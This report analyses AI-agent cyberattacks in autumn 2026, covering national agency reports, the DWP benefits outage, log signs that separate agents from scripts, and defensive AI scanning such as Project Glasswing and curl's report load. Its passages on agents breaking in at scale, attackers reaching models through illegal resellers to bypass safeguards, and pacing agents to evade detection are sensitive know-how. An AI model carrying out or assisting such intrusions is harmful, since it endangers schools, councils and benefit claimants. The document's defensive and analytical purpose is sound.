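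Old systems and slow updates add to the problem. If an organisation installs updates once a month, a fix released on a random day goes uninstalled for about 15 days on average, and for up to a month. Attackers may not wait that long, as the rush of supposed exploits after the fixes of 21 October 2026 showed. That same day, governments in Europe took websites offline because researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A ministry has someone who can make that decision within hours, but a parish council whose website was built by a volunteer years ago may not know that it uses PHP.

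Many British micro businesses pay a supplier, which is often the only realistic way to fill these gaps. A good supplier can install an urgent update for hundreds of clients in an evening, and few of those clients could do it alone. But an intruder who gets into a supplier may be able to reach its clients without attacking each one. AWS found groups of compromised firewalls whose addresses suggested that they belonged either to large organisations or to managed service providers, which run computer systems for others.

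In the invented example, the dental practice was worth only $200 per attempt to an attacker. A provider that looks after 100 similar practices might be worth up to 100 times as much, and none of the practices could tell from its own size how attractive a target it had become. The ShinyHunters affiliates had already used one software supplier to reach its customers.

### No one free to help

Organisations without security staff have usually planned to call incident responders if something goes wrong. These specialists find out how an intruder got in, remove the intruder and help restore the systems. In the autumn of 2026, many incident response firms ran out of staff.

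On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. Segal said his teams had no room for new business. The next day, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described defenders worn down by attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms. By mid-November, three of the best-known response firms, Google's Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll, were struggling to keep up with demand, according to *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found that the response firms he rang were at capacity (Hogg, 2026, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*).

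Most of the 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms Reuters surveyed reported a large rise in break-ins in October. Many put the rise between 30% and 100%, but their figures measure different things.

| Firm | Reported change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold rise in calls from regular customers | Not given |
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
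| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

Counts of calls to incident response firms probably exaggerate the rise in attacks. When firms are full, a victim has to call several of them, and if each victim called three firms instead of one, requests would triple with no increase in attacks. Counts of completed work can understate the rise, because a firm with no spare staff cannot take on more cases. Sophos may have reached a similar limit. Its number of incidents did not change, but its billable hours rose by 23%, which suggests that each case took longer.

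The survey also doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI. The firms blame freely available AI agents, but they gain business when people worry about attacks. Christiaan Beek, a vice-president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, because the increase his firm saw was in less serious intrusions. That is somewhat reassuring for a large company, but a "lower-level" intrusion could still severely disrupt a small charity.

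Whatever caused the shortage, it will probably hurt small organisations most. Response firms tend to serve existing customers first, and some have said publicly that they are turning new ones away. A large company can pay for a standing contract that guarantees help, but a school that starts looking for a responder on the morning of an attack would be a new customer in a month when several of the main firms had no room for new customers.

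### Whether the basics still work

Many security specialists would object that none of this calls for anything new, because most of these attacks still fail against ordinary precautions such as unique passwords, a second check at login, prompt updates and backups that an intruder cannot reach.

The firewall campaign offers the best support for this view. It depended on weak passwords and logins with no second check, and AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems that their owners had updated or closed off. After entering one network, the attacker wrote that its most important systems were "well-protected". When simple methods failed, the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

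In this case, precautions made a difference even after a break-in. But the notes don't establish that basic measures stop most attacks, because AWS counted only the 600 devices the attacker reached, not how many the attacker tried. In the campaign against 1,200 websites, where the total is known, the attack failed against about 92% of targets, but it is unknown how many of those had good security and how many were just lucky.

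Surveys of victims cannot settle the question either. Sophos (2026) asked 226 people who run IT or security in education about subjects including the role of firewalls and second login checks, but all of them worked at institutions that ransomware had already hit. Suppose that 60% of victims used a second login check, compared with 90% of all schools (both figures are invented). Schools without the check would then be six times as likely to become victims as schools with it, even though most victims used it. A survey would need to include schools that escaped to show this.

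The schools that 3AM attacked are harder to use as evidence for either side, because nobody knows how the intruder got in. Some ordinary precautions might still have limited the damage. Bitdefender's advice includes keeping the administrator accounts of separate networks apart and putting security software on every machine. The intruder had reached the 50 machines from one that lacked such software. The attack also lasted nine days, which gave anyone reading the alerts a fair chance to notice it, though the schools may not have had anyone assigned to read them.

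The strongest reason for doubt is that the firewall attacker is a poor guide to later ones. That person failed when something unexpected happened, and agents have improved most at handling the unexpected. In AISI's later tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes completed an attack on Doing Life, the simulated network that followed basic security guidance, and the Astra models did even better on a harder network. Those attacks started inside the networks, so they provide little evidence about precautions that keep intruders out. But they suggest that an organisation can no longer count on an intruder giving up after the first few failures.

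As attempts get cheaper, precautions also have to be better to deter attackers. If the invented dental practice improves its security and cuts the chance of a payment from 2% to 0.2%, the average gain from attacking it falls from $200 to $20. An attacker who spends $100 per attempt will leave it alone. If the price of an attempt then falls to $10, the practice is worth attacking again, even though its security is ten times as good. The improvement would still be well worth making, because the practice would lose money to one attempt in 500 instead of one in 50.

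Good security also helped in the firewall campaign partly because other organizations were careless. The attacker abandoned well-protected networks and attacked some of the many easier ones instead. A person has to give up one target to spend time on another, but someone running many agents can leave one working on the difficult network while the rest attack the easy ones.

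## National reports of AI-agent attacks in autumn 2026

Until November 2026, most public evidence of AI agents in real attacks came from companies that sell AI models or security services. In the last full week of that month, the Swiss, Italian and British cybersecurity agencies each reported such attacks in their own countries. On 30 November, the British prime minister told MPs that AI had helped someone attack the department that pays the country's pensions and benefits.

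National agencies don't sell AI models, and they hear from victims who would never talk to an AI company. But they promise those victims confidentiality, so they publish little that outsiders can check.

### Switzerland's changing count

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed cases on 24 November in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. The attacks affected companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and every attack the agency knew about had succeeded.

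Florian Schütz, the agency's director, gave the first figures two days later in an interview with the public broadcaster SRF. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports five confirmed attacks, four of them successful. Three targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. The victims also included small and medium-sized companies, which came forward voluntarily. There were no major outages, and nobody knew who the attackers were.

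On 2 December, Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported ten attacks, and on 7 December, Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) reported twelve.

| Date | Attacks | Successful | Known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Not given | All | Organisations in at least two sectors |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 | Three infrastructure operators, small and medium-sized firms |
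| 2 December | 10 | 3 | Cantonal authorities (six attacks), two financial firms, an IT provider, an educational institution |
| 7 December | 12 | At least 4, including a paid test | The same, plus the postal sector |

A running total of successful attacks cannot fall from four to three. The most likely explanation is that the December counts leave out companies that reported voluntarily and cover only critical infrastructure, as Inside IT describes them. In that case, the comparable figures are two successes in three attacks as of 26 November and three in ten as of 2 December.

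The December list also shows how broadly Switzerland defines critical infrastructure. More than half of the ten attacks were on cantonal authorities, the regional governments. Attackers broke into three of the ten targets, including an educational institution and an IT provider. These organizations are much closer than dams or power stations to the small and public-interest systems most at risk from attacks that take few resources.

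Counts of AI-agent attacks may include authorised tests. In the postal case, security researchers broke in under a bug-bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find its weaknesses. The Swiss NCSC notes that defenders and attackers use the same agents, so logs from an authorised test and a crime can look very similar.

### Why almost every early attack "succeeded"

A success rate of 80% or 100% is probably so high because organisations are more likely to report attacks that succeed. An organisation notices when someone steals its files, but it may miss a failed attempt or mistake it for the automated scanning that every internet-facing system receives. Suppose agents attacked 100 Swiss organisations and broke into four. If all four reported it, and only one of the other 96 did, the agency would receive five reports and calculate a success rate of 80%, although only 4% of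 the attacks had worked.

The fall to three in ten fits this explanation. After the agency's announcement, organisations with staff who read their logs had a reason to look for failed attempts and report them. The two financial firms, where the attacks failed, are the kind of organisation that could do this.

The Swiss NCSC expects agents to make attacks more frequent and more likely to succeed. These reports are not enough to confirm a higher success rate, but attackers could break into more organisations without one. If they made ten times as many attempts at half the success rate, they would still break into five times as many organisations.

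The numbers are small, though not trivial for Switzerland. The Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) mentions 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about eight a week. If the twelve agent reports arrived over about three weeks, they equalled about half the mandatory reports the agency would normally expect in that time. Publicity may have inflated the count, and one of the twelve was a test.

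The Swiss agency also said that the number of AI attack agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October. This figure counts tools, not attacks, although Inside IT put it under a heading about a doubling of attacks. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that the two agents named in the Swiss notice, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, were examples and not necessarily the ones used in the five cases.

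The University of Lugano is the only Swiss victim that has been publicly named. It disclosed that attackers took the data of about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, told SRF that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and found a way in. Valnegri worried most about identity theft, since someone with the data could apply to a bank, an insurer or a public office in a user's name.

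Schütz does not expect an "apocalypse" of attacks, although he sees them becoming faster and more intense. Raphael Reischuk, a co-founder of the country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, predicts a bigger wave and thinks companies underestimate the risk. These views are compatible, since a wave of small intrusions could be very hard on councils and clinics without coming close to a national disaster.

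### Italy and the UK: larger claims, fewer figures

Italy reported attacks on a larger scale. CSIRT Italia, the incident-response team of the national cybersecurity agency, wrote that AI agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours in cases it had observed itself. Italpress covered the warning on 24 November in *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026). According to The Hacker News, the agents attacked many targets at once without human input and adjusted their actions within seconds.

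CSIRT Italia gave no number of systems or victims. A "system" can be a single exposed server, so a large number of them might mean hundreds of organisations or one badly run company. Breaking into a server is also only the initial access stage of an attack. The Italian description is good evidence of the speed and breadth of initial access, but much weaker evidence of how many victims lost data or had to close.

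Andrea Quacivi, director of the Italian agency, used the occasion to warn chief executives and senior officials that "technological debt", meaning old systems that nobody has replaced or repaired, can now be fatal (Sky TG24, *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI*, 2026).

The UK NCSC also published its warning on 24 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, with victims in several sectors. Some attacks took internet-facing services offline, and others gave intruders a foothold. The agency named ARTEX as the agent attracting most attention. ARTEX was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

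The agency gave no figures here either, so the "marked rise" could be from 5 incidents to 15 or from 500 to 1,500. A council would want to know which when deciding what to spend on security.

The timing also needs explaining. On 3 November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency described a rise that had begun in September, before Horne's warning.

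Both statements can be true, because the first was about attackers using the new flaws and the second was about attacks through old weaknesses. Victims also report late, and investigators may have gone back to September's incidents once they knew what an agent's traces looked like. In that case, part of the rise would reflect better recognition of agent attacks, a problem that also affects Anthropic's figures on banned accounts. But most of the response firms that Reuters surveyed saw more break-ins in October, so better recognition is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

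The UK NCSC says these attacks have become cheap because attackers can combine freely available attack agents with either capable open-weight models or commercial models, which illegal resellers sell access to without permission. This bears on the fourth condition for a practical attack, access to a model without effective safeguards. A developer can ban a customer it knows about, but an attacker who goes through a reseller uses someone else's account.

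### Six days without Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spends more than any other British government department. It pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, including Universal Credit, which millions of people rely on.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected suspicious activity on the evening of Wednesday 25 November and took many public services offline the next day, according to *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026). *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, dates the shutdown to Friday. The department confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate (ABC News, *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack*, 2026).

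People could not make new claims or update existing ones online for Universal Credit or personal independence payment, a benefit for disabled people. The shutdown also affected Tell Us Once, which lets a bereaved family report a death to several public bodies at once.

The Universal Credit platform came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack. Pensions and personal independence payment services were still offline that day, and officials warned that access could be patchy, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Jobcentres and phone lines stayed open throughout.

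The department said it was making regular payments as normal. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) notes that some claimants nevertheless reported late or missing money, and that the government moved 600 civil servants to the phone lines. Few organisations could do the same. A school or district council that loses its online services has to answer the phones with its existing staff, who are often the people trying to restore the systems.

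The six-day outage may reflect a cautious response more than a destructive attack. The department closed the services itself as a precaution, then had to confirm they were safe before reopening them. The closure still hurt people who lost a job that week and needed to make a first claim.

The department said it had "no evidence of customer data loss", although some of the affected systems held personal data. This statement was based on what investigators had found within days, and theft can take much longer to discover. DPP, for example, did not learn that its files had been stolen until the following month.

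### From "does indicate" to "confirming"

Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about the attack to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of MPs that questions the prime minister. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) presents his remarks alongside other official statements from the same day.

Burnham first said that the pace and character of the activity "does indicate" that the attackers had used AI tools. Before he finished his answer, he went further and said, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack." Downing Street was more cautious and said the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI tools. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed AI tools had enabled it.

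"Indicates", "suggested", "believed" and "confirming" express quite different levels of confidence, but the government's only stated reason for any of them was the speed and nature of the activity. Burnham mentioned no further evidence between the first statement and the second. Downing Street's wording therefore better reflects what the government had shown, though investigators may know much more than ministers can say. The government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment.

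Burnham also based the judgement on activity seen "when the attack became apparent", and the intruders may have been inside for some time by then. Fast activity at that point would be evidence about only that stage of the attack. The attackers could still have gained initial access by hand or bought it from another criminal.

The larger difficulty is that "AI-enabled" could describe an attack by someone who asked a chatbot to explain an error message or one in which an agent ran every stage by itself. Burnham did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack.

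Canada made a similar claim the same day about a breach of its export-permit system, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). The two announcements make each other more believable only if each government has separate evidence.

### What speed can and cannot prove

Investigators in a victim's network rarely see the attacker's model. They see logs, which record when each action happened, where it came from and what it did. The agencies and victims cite speed, many simultaneous actions and quick changes of method in these logs as signs of an agent, but each also has an explanation that doesn't involve an agent.

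An attack too fast for a person typing every command could still come from a script, a simple program that runs commands in a fixed order. Attackers have used scripts for decades. At the University of Lugano, the main sign of an AI agent was that the intruder opened all the files at the same time, but an ordinary copying program can do much the same.

Parallel activity alone does not show that an AI agent carried out an attack. Scanning software has long checked thousands of addresses at once, and a human team can work in several networks at the same time.

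A change of method is stronger evidence of an agent, because a simple script that meets an unexpected obstacle either stops or repeats itself. But a skilled team can write a script that tries a list of alternatives, and its choices will look flexible as long as the team expected the obstacles. Better evidence would be a sensible response to something peculiar to that network, made within seconds, while the same thing was happening in several other networks. People can improvise, and scripts can work quickly on many targets, but doing all of this together is hard without an agent. Bitdefender's inference about the British schools fell short of that standard because it relied on timing within one group's networks.

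The value of such signs also depends on how common agents already are. Suppose that very fast activity appears in 90% of attacks by agents and in 30% of attacks by skilled teams with ordinary automation. (These figures are invented.) Seeing it makes an agent three times as likely relative to a team:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (0.90 ÷ 0.30)

If investigators thought beforehand that one such attack in ten involved an agent, the log raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, and they would conclude that an agent was probably not involved. If they thought that half did, the same log raises the probability to 75%, and they would conclude that one probably was.

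More signs help only if they are independent. Three independent signs of this strength would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the first investigator's probability from 10% to 75%. But a fast scripted attack usually works on many files or machines at once. If the parallel activity is a consequence of the same script, it adds no evidence, and the probability reaches only 50%.

This creates a risk of circular reasoning. When an agency announces that AI attacks are rising, investigators reasonably start to expect them and attribute more ambiguous cases to AI, which adds to the reported rise. Agencies can avoid this by recording the evidence for each case and counting the doubtful ones separately, but none has yet done so in public.

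An agent's attack can also be mistaken for a person's, because an attacker can tell the agent to work slowly and during office hours. Many small victims keep too few logs to tell the difference. The official counts could therefore include some attacks that agents did not carry out and still be too low overall.

The Swiss NCSC shares technical indicators for detecting these tools with infrastructure operators, which suggests that it can recognise traces of particular agents. Such traces in a victim's logs would be much stronger evidence of an AI agent than the speed of the attack, but they would not show how closely a person was directing the agent. To determine that, investigators usually need the attacker's own files, as in the firewall campaign that Amazon described, or the records of the company that supplied the model.

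Victims' claims that AI was responsible also call for caution, because an organisation that has lost data may prefer to blame a new and frightening technology rather than an old password. Nothing suggests that the DWP or the university did this, and the agencies have instead stressed how ordinary the weaknesses were.

Whether an AI agent or a script is carrying out an attack makes little difference in the first hours, because the victim has to isolate the same machines either way. The distinction becomes important later, when governments decide whether tighter control of AI models would have prevented the attack.

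### How strong the published evidence is

The table grades the evidence that an attack took place separately from the evidence that AI agents were involved. Evidence of an attack is strong if the victim or a responsible authority has confirmed specific incidents, and fair if an agency has described them only in general terms. Evidence that AI agents were involved would be strong if someone had published direct traces or the attacker's own files. It is fair if an agency that has examined several cases identifies the kind of tool, and weak if it depends on the speed of the attack or on an unsupported statement.

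| Report | An attack took place | AI agents were involved | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases | Strong | Fair | No public evidence for individual cases |
| University of Lugano | Strong | Weak | A script could also have opened the files |
| Italian campaigns | Fair | Fair | No number of systems or victims |
| UK rise since September | Fair | Fair | No figures |
| DWP | Strong | Weak | No account of what the AI did |
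| Canada's export-permit system | Strong | Weak | No account of what the AI did |

The best-known case therefore has some of the weakest evidence that AI was involved. The agencies' less dramatic warnings deserve more weight because they draw on several incidents and describe the tools involved. None is as detailed as what Anthropic and Amazon published about single campaigns.

### Old weaknesses, less time

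The three agencies agree that attackers are getting in through familiar weaknesses. The Swiss NCSC lists easily guessed passwords and known flaws. The UK NCSC found in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that none of the weaknesses was new. CSIRT Italia describes agents that combine known flaws, badly configured systems and stolen logins. Schütz said that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw.

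The three warnings are not fully independent. They appeared within about a day of one another, and all three name ARTEX. The Swiss and British agencies use the same term, "agentic offensive frameworks". The Swiss agency says it is in constant contact with foreign partners, so the agencies had probably shared information beforehand. But each agency describes incidents in its own country, and their shared finding matches what Amazon saw in the firewall campaign.

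It may not apply to the DWP, because the government has not said how the attackers got in. Old weaknesses there would not be surprising, since the government admitted in January that it could not meet its target of protecting all its organisations from known flaws by 2030.

The UK NCSC says that the tools these agents use offer a typical attacker no new capability, but that the agents themselves provide "an uplift in capability". Attackers already had the tools. The uplift comes from an agent that uses them quickly, searches exhaustively, learns from each failure and costs little to run. Anthropic made the same argument about labour after GTG-1002, but the NCSC, unlike Anthropic, has no product to sell.

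The agencies differ slightly on detection. The British agency found the agents noisy and easy to detect, though it said future ones may be stealthier. The Italian agency warned that each action alone looks like normal traffic. Both can be right, because 10,000 ordinary requests in a minute are conspicuous in total, but a filter that judges each request separately could let them all through.

Fast, cheap AI agents make an old weakness more dangerous even if the weakness itself stays the same. Suppose attackers examine a small charity's systems at random times, on average once every three years, and the charity leaves a serious weakness open for 30 days. The chance that an attacker finds it in that time is about 3%. If agents examine the systems once a month on average, the chance rises to about 63%.

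## Finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers do

If AI agents examine a charity's systems every month, its best protection is to have no serious weaknesses for them to find. Defenders can use the same kind of AI to look for weaknesses first, and three projects tried this in 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing searched widely used software, the British government's Project Dromos searched the systems of 18 departments, and AISI searched its own cloud platform. All three found many weaknesses. But finding a weakness protects nobody until someone fixes it and the fix reaches the affected machines, and AI has sped up those steps much less.

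### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company was not yet willing to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, so it gave early access to organisations whose software many others rely on. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, mentions about 50 partners, including Cisco and at least one bank. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the programme later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

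In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla tested the model on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 flaws in one version, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla writes and repairs the browser and sends updates straight to users' machines, so a school that uses Firefox can benefit without doing anything.

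Repairs to other software often involve more people. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Anyone can read open-source code, copy it and build it into other products. Anthropic publishes its totals on a dashboard (2026), and a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) preserves some of the figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
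| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The first row counts every flaw a model suspected, so it is a poor basis for judging repairs. By November, outside security firms had checked only 17% of those candidates and confirmed 94% of the ones they checked. Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it and the firms had too few people, so the backlog starts before maintainers learn of the flaws.

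The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had attributed the low number of patches to the 90 days maintainers normally have before a finder publishes a flaw, to projects that fix flaws without announcing it, and to the existing overload on the people making repairs. By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported in May, so the first reason no longer applied to those flaws.

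VulnCheck, a security company, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the meantime. That count is probably too low, since the dashboard gives 629 and VulnCheck's own tracking found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without those fixes appearing in Anthropic's open-source figures.

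VulnCheck also noticed that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670, and inferred that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise does not support that inference. VulnCheck's broader complaint about slow repairs has better support, since Anthropic's own figures show patches for only one in eight reported flaws.

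The two sides could also argue over how dangerous the flaws were. Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442, which VulnCheck takes as a sign of hype. The low number could mean either that the flaws were harmless or that they were fixed in time, since attackers would exploit none of them if Glasswing worked perfectly.

### Who gets the better tools

Early access to a strong model helps most when the organisation using it owns the code and can change it. Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own programs, helped companies patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, without having to report flaws to volunteers and wait for a patch.

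In August, Anthropic began running these scans on Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, customers receive the findings and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, and a person must approve each fix. This is a sensible way to share an ability without giving customers full access to the model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which resembles OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, relaxes some safeguards for security professionals.

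A primary school has little use for any of these programmes. It owns almost no code, and if a scan found a flaw in its records software, only the supplier could repair it. The school benefits if its supplier takes part, but the supplier may be a small firm too.

### The load on volunteer projects

The open-source project curl shows how the reports affect the people who receive them. Its software transfers data between computers, and its developers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and medical devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, works on it full time because some companies pay for support. Many projects have one maintainer and no such income, so curl is better placed than most to handle the reports.

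By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Someone has to check each claim, judge its severity, fix the flaw, work out when it entered the code and write a public notice. If that took three hours per report (an invented figure), one report a day would take 21 hours a week, more than half a full-time job. Stenberg was working 50-hour weeks before the increase, and wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

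Maintainers used to complain about false AI-generated reports, though they could close those quickly. Stenberg says such reports had practically disappeared by the spring. The newer ones are detailed and usually describe a real problem, so he cannot in good conscience ignore them. Several other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Glasswing itself did little for curl at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, and eventually someone else ran a scan for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, although he considers AI tools in general far better than older code scanners. Curl is an unusually hard test because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months.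 Mythos would probably have found much more in a neglected program.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can ask to join. Curl joined, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 5 were vulnerabilities, all minor; 36 were ordinary bugs; 3 were not bugs; and 1 was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it described.

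These results help explain the argument over Anthropic's accuracy. Of the 45 vulnerabilities the scanner reported, 41 (91%) were real defects, but only 5 (11%) were actually vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 94% figure for reviewed findings includes real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that nobody can normally reach. A scanner can therefore score highly on that measure and still create a lot of work for little added safety.

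To cope, Stenberg's team has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, instead of keeping them secret until a fix is ready. More people can help, but attackers can also read the reports, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The curl team still keeps the most serious flaws private.

Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to a fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will support repairs to widely used projects, automated scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the credits pay for the use of Claude, and curl is most short of experienced people. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but doubts that many will.

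### Searching one's own systems

An organisation can also have weaknesses that no software maker can fix, such as a forgotten account or a badly chosen setting. Project Dromos and AISI's study looked for weaknesses in systems that the government runs itself.

News of Dromos came on 1 December, the day after the prime minister told MPs about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AI models had found more than 1,300 weaknesses across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). That is an average of over 70 per department. Without a breakdown by severity, the total doesn't show how exposed the departments were, though The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presents it as a serious concern. Dozens of reports can contain nothing worse than a minor vulnerability, as curl's 45 did, while a single critical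 weakness might give attackers access to a whole department.

An earlier government trial gives a better idea of what such totals can include. *When AI leaves the lab* reports 407 findings in a month across nine organisations, for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including ways to get past a login or run commands on a government service from outside. Others were weaknesses that staff already knew about and had contained by other means. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* says the government's cyber coordination centre then planned a second phase with more departments and kinds of system. It is unclear whether Dromos was that phase.

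AISI's study was smaller but describes the work in much more detail. Over two weeks, AISI's staff used several models to search for weaknesses in a separate copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The copy had the same defences but no real data. The models began with an ordinary researcher's access, so this was a test of assumed compromise. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model linked five steps into a path that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

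That discovery cost under £150 in model use, and the whole project cost under £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time. If three specialists had each spent the full two weeks on the project at £400 a day (invented figures), their time would have cost £12,000, more than twelve times as much as the models.

The easiest method to set up needed the most expert time. AISI asked a model to read the platform's source code and list the problems, and it produced many "critical" warnings. AISI's most experienced engineers then had to work out which ones mattered, because some were about deliberate choices and others were harmless because of a protection elsewhere. Letting an agent try its ideas on the test copy gave clearer results. A clinic that bought a £150 scan could receive a long list of warnings and have nobody who could tell which one to fix first.

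An attacker has less sorting to do. A defender who receives 100 warnings has to decide what to do about each, while an attacker needs only one weakness that works and can have an agent try them in turn. AISI's study suggests that some defenders would not notice the attempts. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, although a more advanced one caught some of it, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials.

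### One flaw from discovery to installation

Even diligent maintainers can take weeks to release a fix. Mythos found a minor flaw in curl, and the report reached curl's maintainers on 6 May. They spent several hours narrowing its five claims to one, and planned to publish the fix with their next release in late June, about seven weeks after the report. They would have released a fix for a critical flaw sooner.

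After the curl project releases a fix, the maker of a printer, medical device or records system that contains curl has to add the new version to its product, test it and send out an update. Then the school that uses the product, its IT supplier or an automatic system has to install the update. A delay at any of these steps leaves the school exposed, however quickly an AI model found the flaw.

| Step | Who does the work | Recent evidence on time |
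|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, companies or attackers using AI | One path found during AISI's two-week study |
| Checking and reporting | Security specialists | 83% of Anthropic's candidates still unchecked in November |
| Repair | The software's maintainers or maker | Two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview |
| Release | Maintainers, then makers of products that contain the software | About seven weeks from report to planned release for curl's minor flaw |
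| Installation | The organisation, its supplier or an automatic system | Often delayed until the next planned maintenance period |

Anthropic's two-week average for patching a flaw is probably optimistic. When Anthropic gave the figure in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out the slower ones that aren't finished. ActiveState, which sells services for managing open-source software and so has a commercial reason to stress delays, puts the average time to deal with a critical flaw at more than 60 days. Both figures can be right, because writing a patch is only part of dealing with a flaw.

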